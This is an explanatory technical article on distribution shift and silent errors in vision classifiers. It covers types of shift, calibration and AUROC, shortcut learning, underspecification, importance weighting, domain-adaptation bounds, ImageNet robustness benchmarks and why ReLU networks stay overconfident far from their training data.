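# Distribution shift and silent errors in vision models

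## What is distribution shift, and when is an error silent?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, or "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" for the view from a vehicle. Developers gather images with known labels, called the training data, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels. People then use the finished model on other images, often from another hospital, camera, city or season. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the images in use, whether in the images themselves or in their labels. Some shifts are harmless, but others make the model wrong more often. A wrong answer is most dangerous when it has high confidence and triggers no alarm, because then nobody has a reason to check it. Such an answer is called a silent error,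 or "silent failure" in many papers.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observe that papers from four research fields open with much the same warning, that classifiers may fail silently when the data differ from the training data, but then test different things. Much of the difficulty is in keeping three questions separate: whether an image is unusual, whether the answer is wrong, and whether anything flagged a possible error.

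### From an image to a probability

A computer stores a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 50,176 brightness values. A neural network passes this list through many layers of arithmetic to produce a much shorter list of perhaps two thousand numbers, called features. Training adjusts the network so that images of the same class tend to get similar features. The last layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums, called logits, can take any value, positive or negative.

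A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For class k with logit z_k, the softmax probability is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. If "pneumonia" has a logit of 2 and "no pneumonia" a logit of 0, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.88, is usually called its confidence. A larger gap between the logits gives a higher confidence, so logits of 4 and 0 would give 0.98. The probabilities add up to 1 for any picture, so this model would assign even a photograph of a house to one of the two classes, with a confidence of at least 0.5.

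Before release, developers test the model on images that they kept out of training. Suppose it gets 950 of 1,000 such images right. Its accuracy is 95%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. This is a sound estimate for further images from the same source, because the test images are a random sample of that source. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the risk (average loss) measured on a sample approaches the true risk as the sample grows, provided that the sample comes from the distribution that matters. If it comes from a different distribution, more test images only give a more precise estimate of the risk on that distribution.

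*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example of how little we can learn about one source from a test on another. The second source has the same pictures of cats and dogs as the first, but with every label swapped. A model with 95% accuracy on the first source has 5% on the second. Nobody could detect this from the original test or from any number of unlabelled pictures from the second source, because the pictures are the same. Any claim about a model's accuracy on a new source therefore depends on an assumption about how that source relates to the original one.

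The same chapter describes a more realistic case. A company building self-driving cars trained a roadside detector partly on synthetic images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from that engine but failed disastrously in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The test images had this texture too, so they could not reveal the problem. Such problems are also hard to detect in deployment. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that images from clinical use arrive without correct labels, which makes performance there difficult or impossible to measure.

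### Four names for what changes

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that image together with that label, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Distribution shift means that P(x, y), the joint distribution of images x and labels y, differs between training and deployment. We can write this distribution as P(x)P(y|x), which is how common an image is times how likely each label is for it. We can also write it as P(y)P(x|y), which is how common a class is times how likely members of that class are to look like x. The common types of shift are named according to which of these factors changes.

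**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *Covariate* is the statistical term for an input variable, and Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced "covariate shift" in the title of a 2000 paper. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that the usual causes in medicine are differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations. In driving, a model trained on daytime images may be used at dusk, when the images are darker but pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians. The definition is an idealisation, because P(y|x) can change too. If dusk or a cheap scanner removes detail, two objects that once looked different may produce the same image.

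**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Medical papers often call it prevalence shift. For example, pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same as in summer. A driving model may also move from a district with few cyclists to one with many, where the cyclists look the same.

Label shift can make a model's predicted probabilities wrong even when a disease looks the same on an X-ray and doctors define it the same way. Suppose a certain cloudy patch appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. In a training set where half the patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the patch an 89% chance of having the disease. In a screening programme where 5% have it, the chance is 30%, but a model that learned the 89% figure will still output it.

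**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x) that comes from the labels, so that the same image now has a different correct answer. Taking images more carefully does not prevent it. Castro and colleagues call it *annotation shift* and give the example of medical centres with slightly different annotation policies or grading scales. One centre may grade a scan as mild disease and another may grade the same scan as moderate. In driving, one team may label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another as a cyclist.

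**Domain shift** is a move to another identifiable source of images, such as a new hospital, camera or city, and it may combine any of the above. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes an example in dermatology, where the training images came from clinics in the United States and the new ones from Australia and New Zealand. The technology, population, disease prevalence and season all differed. Moving a driving model from a dry city to a snowy one with more cyclists and different road signs similarly combines several changes.

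Papers define types of shift differently, so a reader needs to check the formula as well as the name. In his introductory chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey uses "domain shift" only for a change in the measuring system. Tamang and colleagues count new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, as concept shift, while Jaeger and colleagues put them in a separate category. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift with P(y|x) held fixed, but its method adjusts the mix of classes without changing the images within each class, which makes sense only if P(x|y) is held fixed instead.

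Real cases do not always fit a single category of shift. Suppose that a hospital buys a new scanner and reserves it for its sickest patients. The scanner changes how each disease looks, and the choice of patients changes how common each disease is, so the case has features of both covariate shift and label shift. Castro and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model for outlining brain tumours is trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, taken on a 3-tesla machine, and then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The new images are of lower quality, and the new patients differ in age, which also means differences in brain size and in how often each type of tumour occurs.

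The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. If the share of "disease" answers at the hospital rises from 10% to 25%, disease may have become more common, or a change of scanner may have made the model more likely to give that answer. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the two can affect a model's outputs in similar ways. Simple recalibration often corrects for a change in prevalence, but it can make the probabilities much worse if the scanner is what changed.

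A shift can exactly fit the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift if every image determines its label, so that P(y|x) is always 0 or 1. An influx of sick patients then changes P(y) but not P(x|y), which is label shift, and it also changes P(x) but not P(y|x), which is covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends treating such a case as label shift because a short list of classes is easier to work with than a space of images.

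### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

A confidence of 0.90 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if about 90 of every 100 answers with confidence 0.90 are right, and likewise at other levels. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and it does not help to pick out the wrong ones. If a model gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.95 and 950 are right, its calibration is perfect, but the 50 errors have the same confidence as the right answers. Another model might give all its right answers confidence 0.60 and all its wrong answers 0.55. If 95% of its answers are right, it is badly calibrated, yet a cut-off at 0.58 would catch every error. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) calls the prevention of silent failures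 "orthogonal" to calibration in this sense.

These two models differ in ranking, which is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes the AUROC as the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. Here the positives are right answers, the negatives are wrong answers, and the score is the model's confidence. If three right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong answers have 0.80 and 0.60, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.70 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does the model above whose confidence is always 0.95, because a tie counts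 as half.

An AUROC means little unless the reader knows which cases count as positive. Separating sick from healthy patients is diagnosis, separating right from wrong answers is failure detection, and separating shifted from ordinary images is out-of-distribution detection. In failure detection, AUROC also does not reflect how many errors the model makes. A model that is wrong 4% of the time and one that is wrong 40% of the time can both reach 0.83, which is one reason Traub and colleagues do not accept it as a measure of a whole system.

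### The exact meaning of "silent"

Suppose now that a hospital acts on confidence. It accepts an answer when the score is at or above a threshold and sends the image to a radiologist when the score is below. The score may be the highest softmax probability, or it may come from a separate method; the general name is a confidence scoring function. Bungert and colleagues define a silent failure as a case that defeats both the classifier and this function. In symbols, with m(x) for the model's answer, g(x) for the score and τ for the threshold, an error is silent when

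m(x) ≠ y and g(x) ≥ τ

Where other monitors watch the images as well, the error is silent only if none of them reacts.

Whether an error is silent therefore depends on the confidence score and the threshold as well as the model. A wrong answer with confidence 0.85 is silent at a threshold of 0.80 but caught at 0.90. Bungert and colleagues show a wrong answer on an image from a new clinical centre for which the softmax confidence was low and would have caught the error, but a learned score called DeepGamblers was high for the same model and answer.

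The rate of silent errors also depends on the denominator. Suppose a system accepts its answers for 800 of 1,000 images, and 40 of those answers are wrong. Then 5% of accepted answers are silent errors, which is the relevant rate for a patient whose result has already been accepted. A hospital that wants to know how often any incoming image will lead to a silent error would divide by all 1,000 images, which gives 4%. Traub and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods should average the second kind of rate over thresholds.

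An image can be shifted or not, the model's answer can be right or wrong, and the score can be flagged or not, which makes eight combinations. The two examples of silent errors below come from Bungert and colleagues, and the other six examples are invented.

| Image | Answer | Flagged? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | Right | No | Ordinary success | A typical mole from the training clinics, correctly labelled benign at 0.97 |
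| Not shifted | Right | Yes | False alarm | A borderline mole from the same clinics, correctly labelled benign at 0.55 |
| Not shifted | Wrong | Yes | Caught error | A half-hidden cyclist on a familiar street, labelled pedestrian at 0.50 |
| Not shifted | Wrong | No | Silent error | A malignant lung nodule with the look of a benign one |
| Shifted | Right | No | Harmless shift | A car in the first snow of the year, correctly labelled at 0.96 |
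| Shifted | Right | Yes | False alarm | A pedestrian at dusk, correctly labelled at 0.55 |
| Shifted | Wrong | Yes | Caught error | A blurred X-ray from a new hospital, wrongly labelled healthy at 0.52 |
| Shifted | Wrong | No | Silent error | A malignant skin lesion from a new centre, labelled benign with high confidence |

Silent errors can occur without distribution shift. In the lung CT images that Bungert and colleagues used, malignant nodules were typically small, bright and round, while benign ones were larger, darker and less cohesive. Among test images from the same source as the training data, the model's most confident errors were nodules that looked like the other class. Some apparent errors of this sort may come from wrong labels. One skin lesion labeled malignant lay deep among the benign ones in the model's feature space, and Bungert and colleagues suggest that either the training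 data held too few lesions of its type or the label was wrong.

In their skin-lesion example, the shift came from keeping all the images from one cancer centre out of training and using them as the deployment data. Some malignant lesions from that centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training images, so they resembled the benign ones. The classifier got them wrong, and the errors could not be detected from the score.

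A model can also classify a shifted image correctly, and Jaeger and colleagues base much of their criticism on this possibility. They imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. An image of an ape from a breed missing from the training images is shifted, but "ape" is still the correct answer and the model may well give it. For a meerkat, neither available answer is right. A detector of unusual images should flag both animals, while a detector of errors should flag the ape only if the model gets it wrong. They write that researchers working on out-of-distribution detection commonly state the goal of finding errors but then evaluate their methods on finding shifted images.

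A detector can identify shifted images perfectly and still be poor at identifying errors. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images are shifted, and that the model is wrong on 40 of those and on 20 of the others. A detector that flags exactly the 500 shifted images has an AUROC of 1 for detecting shift. But it flags only 40 of the 60 errors, along with 460 images the model got right, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.59.

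## Why does accuracy fall when the images change?

A pedestrian detector that works well in one city can work badly in the next for several reasons. The new city may simply have more of the scenes that the detector always got wrong, such as people half hidden behind parked cars. The detector may have relied on a cue that held only in the first city, such as the pattern painted on its crossings. Training may have produced one of many possible detectors that were equally accurate in the first city but not in the second. Or the new images may lack the information needed to detect pedestrians, because the camera is poor or the streets are dark.

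These causes often occur together, but their remedies differ. A model that detects half-hidden people poorly would benefit from more training images of them, but more training cannot help it find a pedestrian the camera did not record.

### A cue that works at only one hospital

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a rule that does well on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from elsewhere. In one of its examples, a classifier recognizes cows on grass but fails on a cow on a beach because it had learned to detect the grass.

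A hospital collects X-rays, half of them from patients with a disease. Staff put a small marker on the images of patients they think are sick, and its presence or absence matches the label in 95% of cases. The true sign of the disease, a shadow in the lung, matches the label in 85%. At a new hospital, the marker matches in only 50% of cases, no better than chance, while the shadow still matches in 85%. In this example, the errors of the two cues are independent.

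In the training images, a rule that uses only the marker is right 95% of the time, and one that uses only the shadow is right 85% of the time. Combining them does not help, because the cues disagree on 1,850 of 10,000 training images and the marker is right on 1,425 of those. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the marker. At the new hospital, this rule is right half the time.

Testing on more images from the first hospital cannot reveal the problem. On 1,000 such images, the marker rule gets about 950 right and the shadow rule about 850. Both figures are correct for that hospital, but a developer who uses them to choose between two models will choose the one that fails elsewhere. Researchers have found real pneumonia models that relied on markers of this kind.

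A network can also learn a shortcut when the intended rule fits the training images just as well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have distinguished them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. The researchers explain that the usual training loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the usual training algorithms favour simple functions. Which functions are simple depends on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used location this way.

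Collecting more images from the same kind of source does not remove a shortcut if the correlation it relies on is real. Cows usually stand on grass, so a million more photographs of cows will mostly show grass too.

Whether the marker example is covariate shift depends on how we define the input x. If x is the marker alone, P(y|x) changes, because the chance of disease given a marker falls from 95% to 50%. P(y|x) also changes if x is the marker and the shadow together. A patient with a marker but no shadow has a 77% chance of disease at the first hospital and a 15% chance at the second. The example is pure covariate shift only if x is the whole image and the image contains enough other detail to determine the diagnosis without the marker. Then each image has the same correct label at both hospitals, and only the frequency of each kind of image differs.

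### Equally good models that differ elsewhere

In the marker example, the training data favour one rule, so retraining the model would produce the same defect. Suppose instead that the marker had matched the label in 85% of training cases, as the shadow did. The two rules would then be equally accurate in training, and something arbitrary, such as the random numbers from which training starts, could determine which one the model learned. At the new hospital, the marker rule would be right 50% of the time and the shadow rule 85%.

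D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out images from the training source. To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the random seed. The copies' average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Sampling noise for 50,000 test images is only about 0.2 points, so it cannot explain the larger spread. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

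The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. Two of them gave different answers to 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs, which show everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Part of this difference comes from the choice of classes, since the two copies disagreed on 25% of the ImageNet photographs in classes that ObjectNet also contains.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. AUROC for diagnosis varied more from copy to copy on these images than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 test images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not account for the difference (p = 0.007).

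Underspecification explains why similar models fall by different amounts better than it explains why they all fall. Every ResNet-50 copy lost more than 45 points on the pixelated images, and the choice of seed changed the result by only a few points. But fifty seeds may not cover all the equally good models, and a search for different ones might find larger gaps between them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) supports this kind of search, since it uses the number of different models that fit the same data to measure how far the data are from determining the rule.

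### Reweighting the training images

If the shift is pure covariate shift, there is a classical correction called importance weighting. Write p(x) for the frequency of image x in training, q(x) for its frequency in deployment, and L(f(x), y) for the loss when model f sees x and the label is y. The average loss in deployment is

E_q[L] = Σ_x q(x) Σ_y P(y|x) L(f(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

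E_q[L] = Σ_x p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · Σ_y P(y|x) L(f(x), y) = E_p[w(x) L], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training images, with each image weighted by w(x). If night scenes make up 10% of the training images and 40% of the images in use, each night image gets a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of 0.67. Developers can estimate the weights using unlabelled images from the new source, for example by training a second classifier to tell new images from old ones.

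The derivation holds only if the labelling rule is the same in both sources. Every image that can occur in deployment must also be possible in training, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

The correction can fail if the labelling rule differs, as the marker example shows. Here x is the marker and the shadow together. The two cues agree on 81.5% of training images but only 50% of images at the new hospital, so training images where they agree get a weight of 0.61 and the others get 2.70. On the weighted training images, the marker rule appears to be 88% accurate and the shadow rule 61%, so the correction still favours the marker rule. At the new hospital, the marker rule is actually 50% accurate and the shadow rule 85%.

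If the whole image does determine the diagnosis, the conditions hold. Images whose marker contradicts the label make up 5% of training images and 50% of deployment images, so they get a weight of 10, and the rest get 0.53. The weighted accuracies are now the correct 50% and 85%, but they are less precise because half of the total weight is on 500 of the 10,000 images. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this loss of precision, and here it is 1,900. If the marker had matched the label in 99.9% of training cases, ten images would have a weight of 500 each, and the effective sample size would be about 40. If it had always matched, weighting could not help, because the training set would have no images whose marker contradicts the label.

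*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which training points and deployment points alternate along a line, like odd and even numbers. Every training point is labeled 0 and every deployment point is labeled 1. No point appears in both sets, so the example satisfies the definition of covariate shift. Any method that compares how many points fall in each interval finds almost no difference between the sets. But the best simple rule for the training points is wrong on nearly all the deployment points.

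Photographs raise the same problem because two of them almost never match in every pixel, so any correction must assume that similar images have similar labels. Tamang and colleagues list overlap as an assumption of domain adaptation, which adjusts a model using unlabelled images from the new source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, where reweighting greatly reduces the error on one and greatly increases it on the other.

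### A bound on the error at the new source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a two-class model can do on a new source. Call the training source S and the new source T, and let h be any rule from a fixed class of rules. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4 √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

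- ε_T(h) is the error rate on the new source, which we want to know.
- ε_S(h) is the error rate on the training source, which an ordinary test estimates.
- d(S, T) measures how different the two sources look to this class of rules. For any two rules, compare how often they disagree on images from S and on images from T. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces, and it needs only unlabelled images.
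- The square root allows for estimating d(S, T) from m images of each source. D is the VC dimension, the largest number of images that rules in the class could label in every possible way.
- λ is the lowest total error, on S plus on T, that any single rule in the class achieves. Nobody can measure it without labels from the new source.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the new source T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on T at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on S, and on S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

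In the marker example, suppose the class contains only the marker rule and the shadow rule, and there are enough images to ignore the square root. The marker rule's training error is 0.05. The two rules disagree on 18.5% of images at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so half the divergence is 0.315. The shadow rule has the lower total error across the two hospitals, 0.15 + 0.15, so λ is 0.30. The bound is therefore 0.665, and the marker rule's true error at the second hospital is 0.50. A developer without labels from the second hospital would know only the 0.05 and the 0.315. If the developer assumed that λ was close to zero, the bound would come to about 0.365, which is below the true error.

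The bound is too loose to predict the error of a real network. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million images from each source and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is 0.68, and large networks have far higher VC dimensions. The bound is useful for showing what must be assumed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that, without labels from the new source, neither a small divergence nor a small λ alone guarantees success for any learning algorithm, even under covariate shift.

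### ImageNetV2 and the effect of harder images

By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that the models had become tuned to them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to find out, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to select those showing the intended class, following the original instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, has ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes.

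Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test set. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Tuning to the old test set probably didn't cause the drop, because the models' ranking hardly changed and the better models lost slightly less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues found a more likely cause in the selection of photographs. For each image they had recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class. They drew three test sets from the same pool:

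| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet this one choice moved accuracy by about 14 points.

ImageNetV2 was supposed to match the original ImageNet in selection frequency, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it did not. With only about ten workers judging each image, some unclear photographs got high scores by luck. The raw Flickr pool contained many more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so more of its high scores were lucky. When 40 workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and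 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this bias, only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 came from a larger share of hard images, and did not require a new kind of image or the failure of a shortcut the model had learned. The drop also shows how much reported accuracy depends on decisions that few users of a model hear about.

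### ImageNet-C and images of poor quality

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) altered existing test photographs instead of collecting new ones. They made their test set, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test would measure performance on unfamiliar ones.

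For each of 15 kinds of image damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over five levels of severity and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how far each model's error rose above its own error on clean images, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

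Severe damage can remove the information a classifier needs, but lost information was not the main reason for the worst results. D'Amour and colleagues found that ResNet-50 classified 9.1% of photographs correctly at the most severe contrast setting. BiT, a larger model that Google had first trained on about 300 million other images, classified 46.2% of the same photographs correctly, so at least that share still contained enough information. On pixelated images, BiT got 55.5% right and ResNet-50 got 19.7%. BiT was both larger and trained on more data, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

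### Robustness or familiar training data?

Developers now train many vision models on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, and they easily found examples in LAION-400M. A model trained on these collections may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar corruptions. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work on smaller models, in which methods of altering training images improved ImageNet-C scores only because the alterations resembled the test corruptions.

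To test vision models on unfamiliar images, researchers designed six artificial distortions that should be very rare on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another redraws it as bent vertical lines. They applied the distortions to photographs from 16 broad classes and tested 58 models. The models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off near the top, but their scores on the new distortions were lower and varied much more from model to model. This supports the view that the ImageNet-C scores had been raised by training data containing similar distortions.

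Li and colleagues also checked how much information the distortions destroy. They took a large model already trained on two billion web images and trained it further on distorted photographs. It had been 99.8% accurate on undistorted photographs.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points regained | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 | 19.2 |
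| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 | 6.2 |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Overlaid shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 | 10.0 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Extra training recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the model had been making errors on images that contained enough information. Lost information can explain at most the remaining loss, which is small for vertical lines and large for stickers. The extra training probably taught the model cues specific to each distortion, so the recovery shows that familiar data helps, not that the model became more robust in general.

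Newer models also seem to have become better at handling images unlike those they trained on. Before any training on the distortions, the best models were far ahead of the best of 19 human volunteers on stickers, overlaid shapes and the checkerboard, and roughly level on the other three, although people still beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. In similar comparisons a few years earlier, people had been far ahead. The distorted pictures were probably unfamiliar to the models, since the web is unlikely to contain many like them. It is unknown how much of the models' progress on ImageNet-C comes from this improvement and how much from familiarity with the corruptions. The study also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on some of the images, and both had difficulty. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these results probably understate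 what the best systems can do now.

Even where people and models are equally accurate, they often get different images wrong. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between human and model errors on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. They found values between 0 and 0.4. A person who finds a distorted image easy to recognize therefore cannot assume the model will get it right.

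## Why does a model stay confident when it is wrong?

A fall in accuracy would do less harm if confidence fell with it, because a hospital could then send the images the model was unsure about to a radiologist. Confidence often falls, but not far enough. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The network's average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs from the same collection and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, for which all ten answers are wrong. A model with no evidence for any class would give each a probability of 0.10.

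### Softmax has no "none of these"

Softmax uses only the differences between logits. With two classes, the confidence in the leading class is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap between the two logits. Logits of 102 and 100, or of −98 and −100, therefore give the same 0.88 as logits of 2 and 0. If we read a logit as the evidence for a class, 102 and 100 mean strong evidence for both classes, while −98 and −100 mean strong evidence against both, but the confidence is the same because there is no class for "neither".

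When a two-class model gives each class 0.5, the image may be a borderline case, or it may have nothing to do with either class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the training distribution. Models give unusually low confidence to ImageNet photographs that show several objects, even though these photographs come from the training distribution. Their confidence on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, looked just like their confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

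Confidence also depends on how strong the features are. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If we ignore the constant, tripling every feature triples every logit. Logits of 2 and 0 become 6 and 0, and the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.998, even though the mix of features is the same. Sometimes the extra confidence is reasonable, since a lesion with a far more irregular outline may be more clearly malignant. But softmax raises the confidence in the same way if the features are stronger only because someone turned up the contrast.

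### A theorem about images far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that this growth has no limit for ReLU networks, a common type of network. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many vision models, including ResNet-50, use it as their main non-linear step. Write an image as a vector x of pixel values, and let αx be that image with every value multiplied by α. As α grows, αx moves along a ray away from the all-black image.

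The theorem applies to a network whose logits have the form Vx + a in each region of the input space, where the matrix V and vector a depend on the region. If no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a growing factor α.

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits have the form Vx + a. Each pattern holds in a convex region with flat sides, and there are finitely many patterns.
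2. A ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, because the region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. With finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and stay there.
3. In that last region, the logit of class j is α(v_j · x) + a_j, where v_j is row j of V. Let k be the class with the largest v_j · x. Its lead over class j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j). The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is fixed.
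4. The confidence in k is 1 divided by 1 + Σ exp(−lead over j), summed over the other classes. Every lead grows without limit, so the confidence tends to 1.

The condition on the rows rules out a permanent tie. If two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between them would never grow. If the rows differ, a tie occurs only when x lies exactly on a particular plane, and "almost every" excludes those points.

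Suppose the logits in the last region are 3α − 1 and α + 2, so that the first class leads by 2α − 3. At α = 1, the second class is ahead with a confidence of 0.73. The first class has a confidence of 0.999 at α = 5 and is within 0.00000004 of 1 at α = 10. The proof holds whether or not the first class is correct.

This behaviour depends on how the network computes its logits, not on softmax alone. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which compute each logit from the distance between x and the training images. When x is far from all of these images, every logit approaches zero, so with K classes the confidence approaches 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theorem also does not cover networks with layer normalisation, which rescales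 the features to a standard size and so keeps the logits within fixed limits. Vision transformers, a newer family of models, normally use it. Their confidence cannot tend to exactly 1 in this way, but a logit gap of only 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

### Real pixels have a maximum value

A camera cannot record a pixel brighter than its maximum, so no photograph lies far out along one of these rays. Hein and colleagues say their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. To measure how far out the problem starts, they multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

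Clipping every value above the maximum back to the maximum then made the images valid again. The CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them. A network can therefore be highly confident on meaningless images whose pixel values are within the normal range. But at a factor of 8.1, clipping set about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the images were mostly white and unlike images from a hospital or a car.

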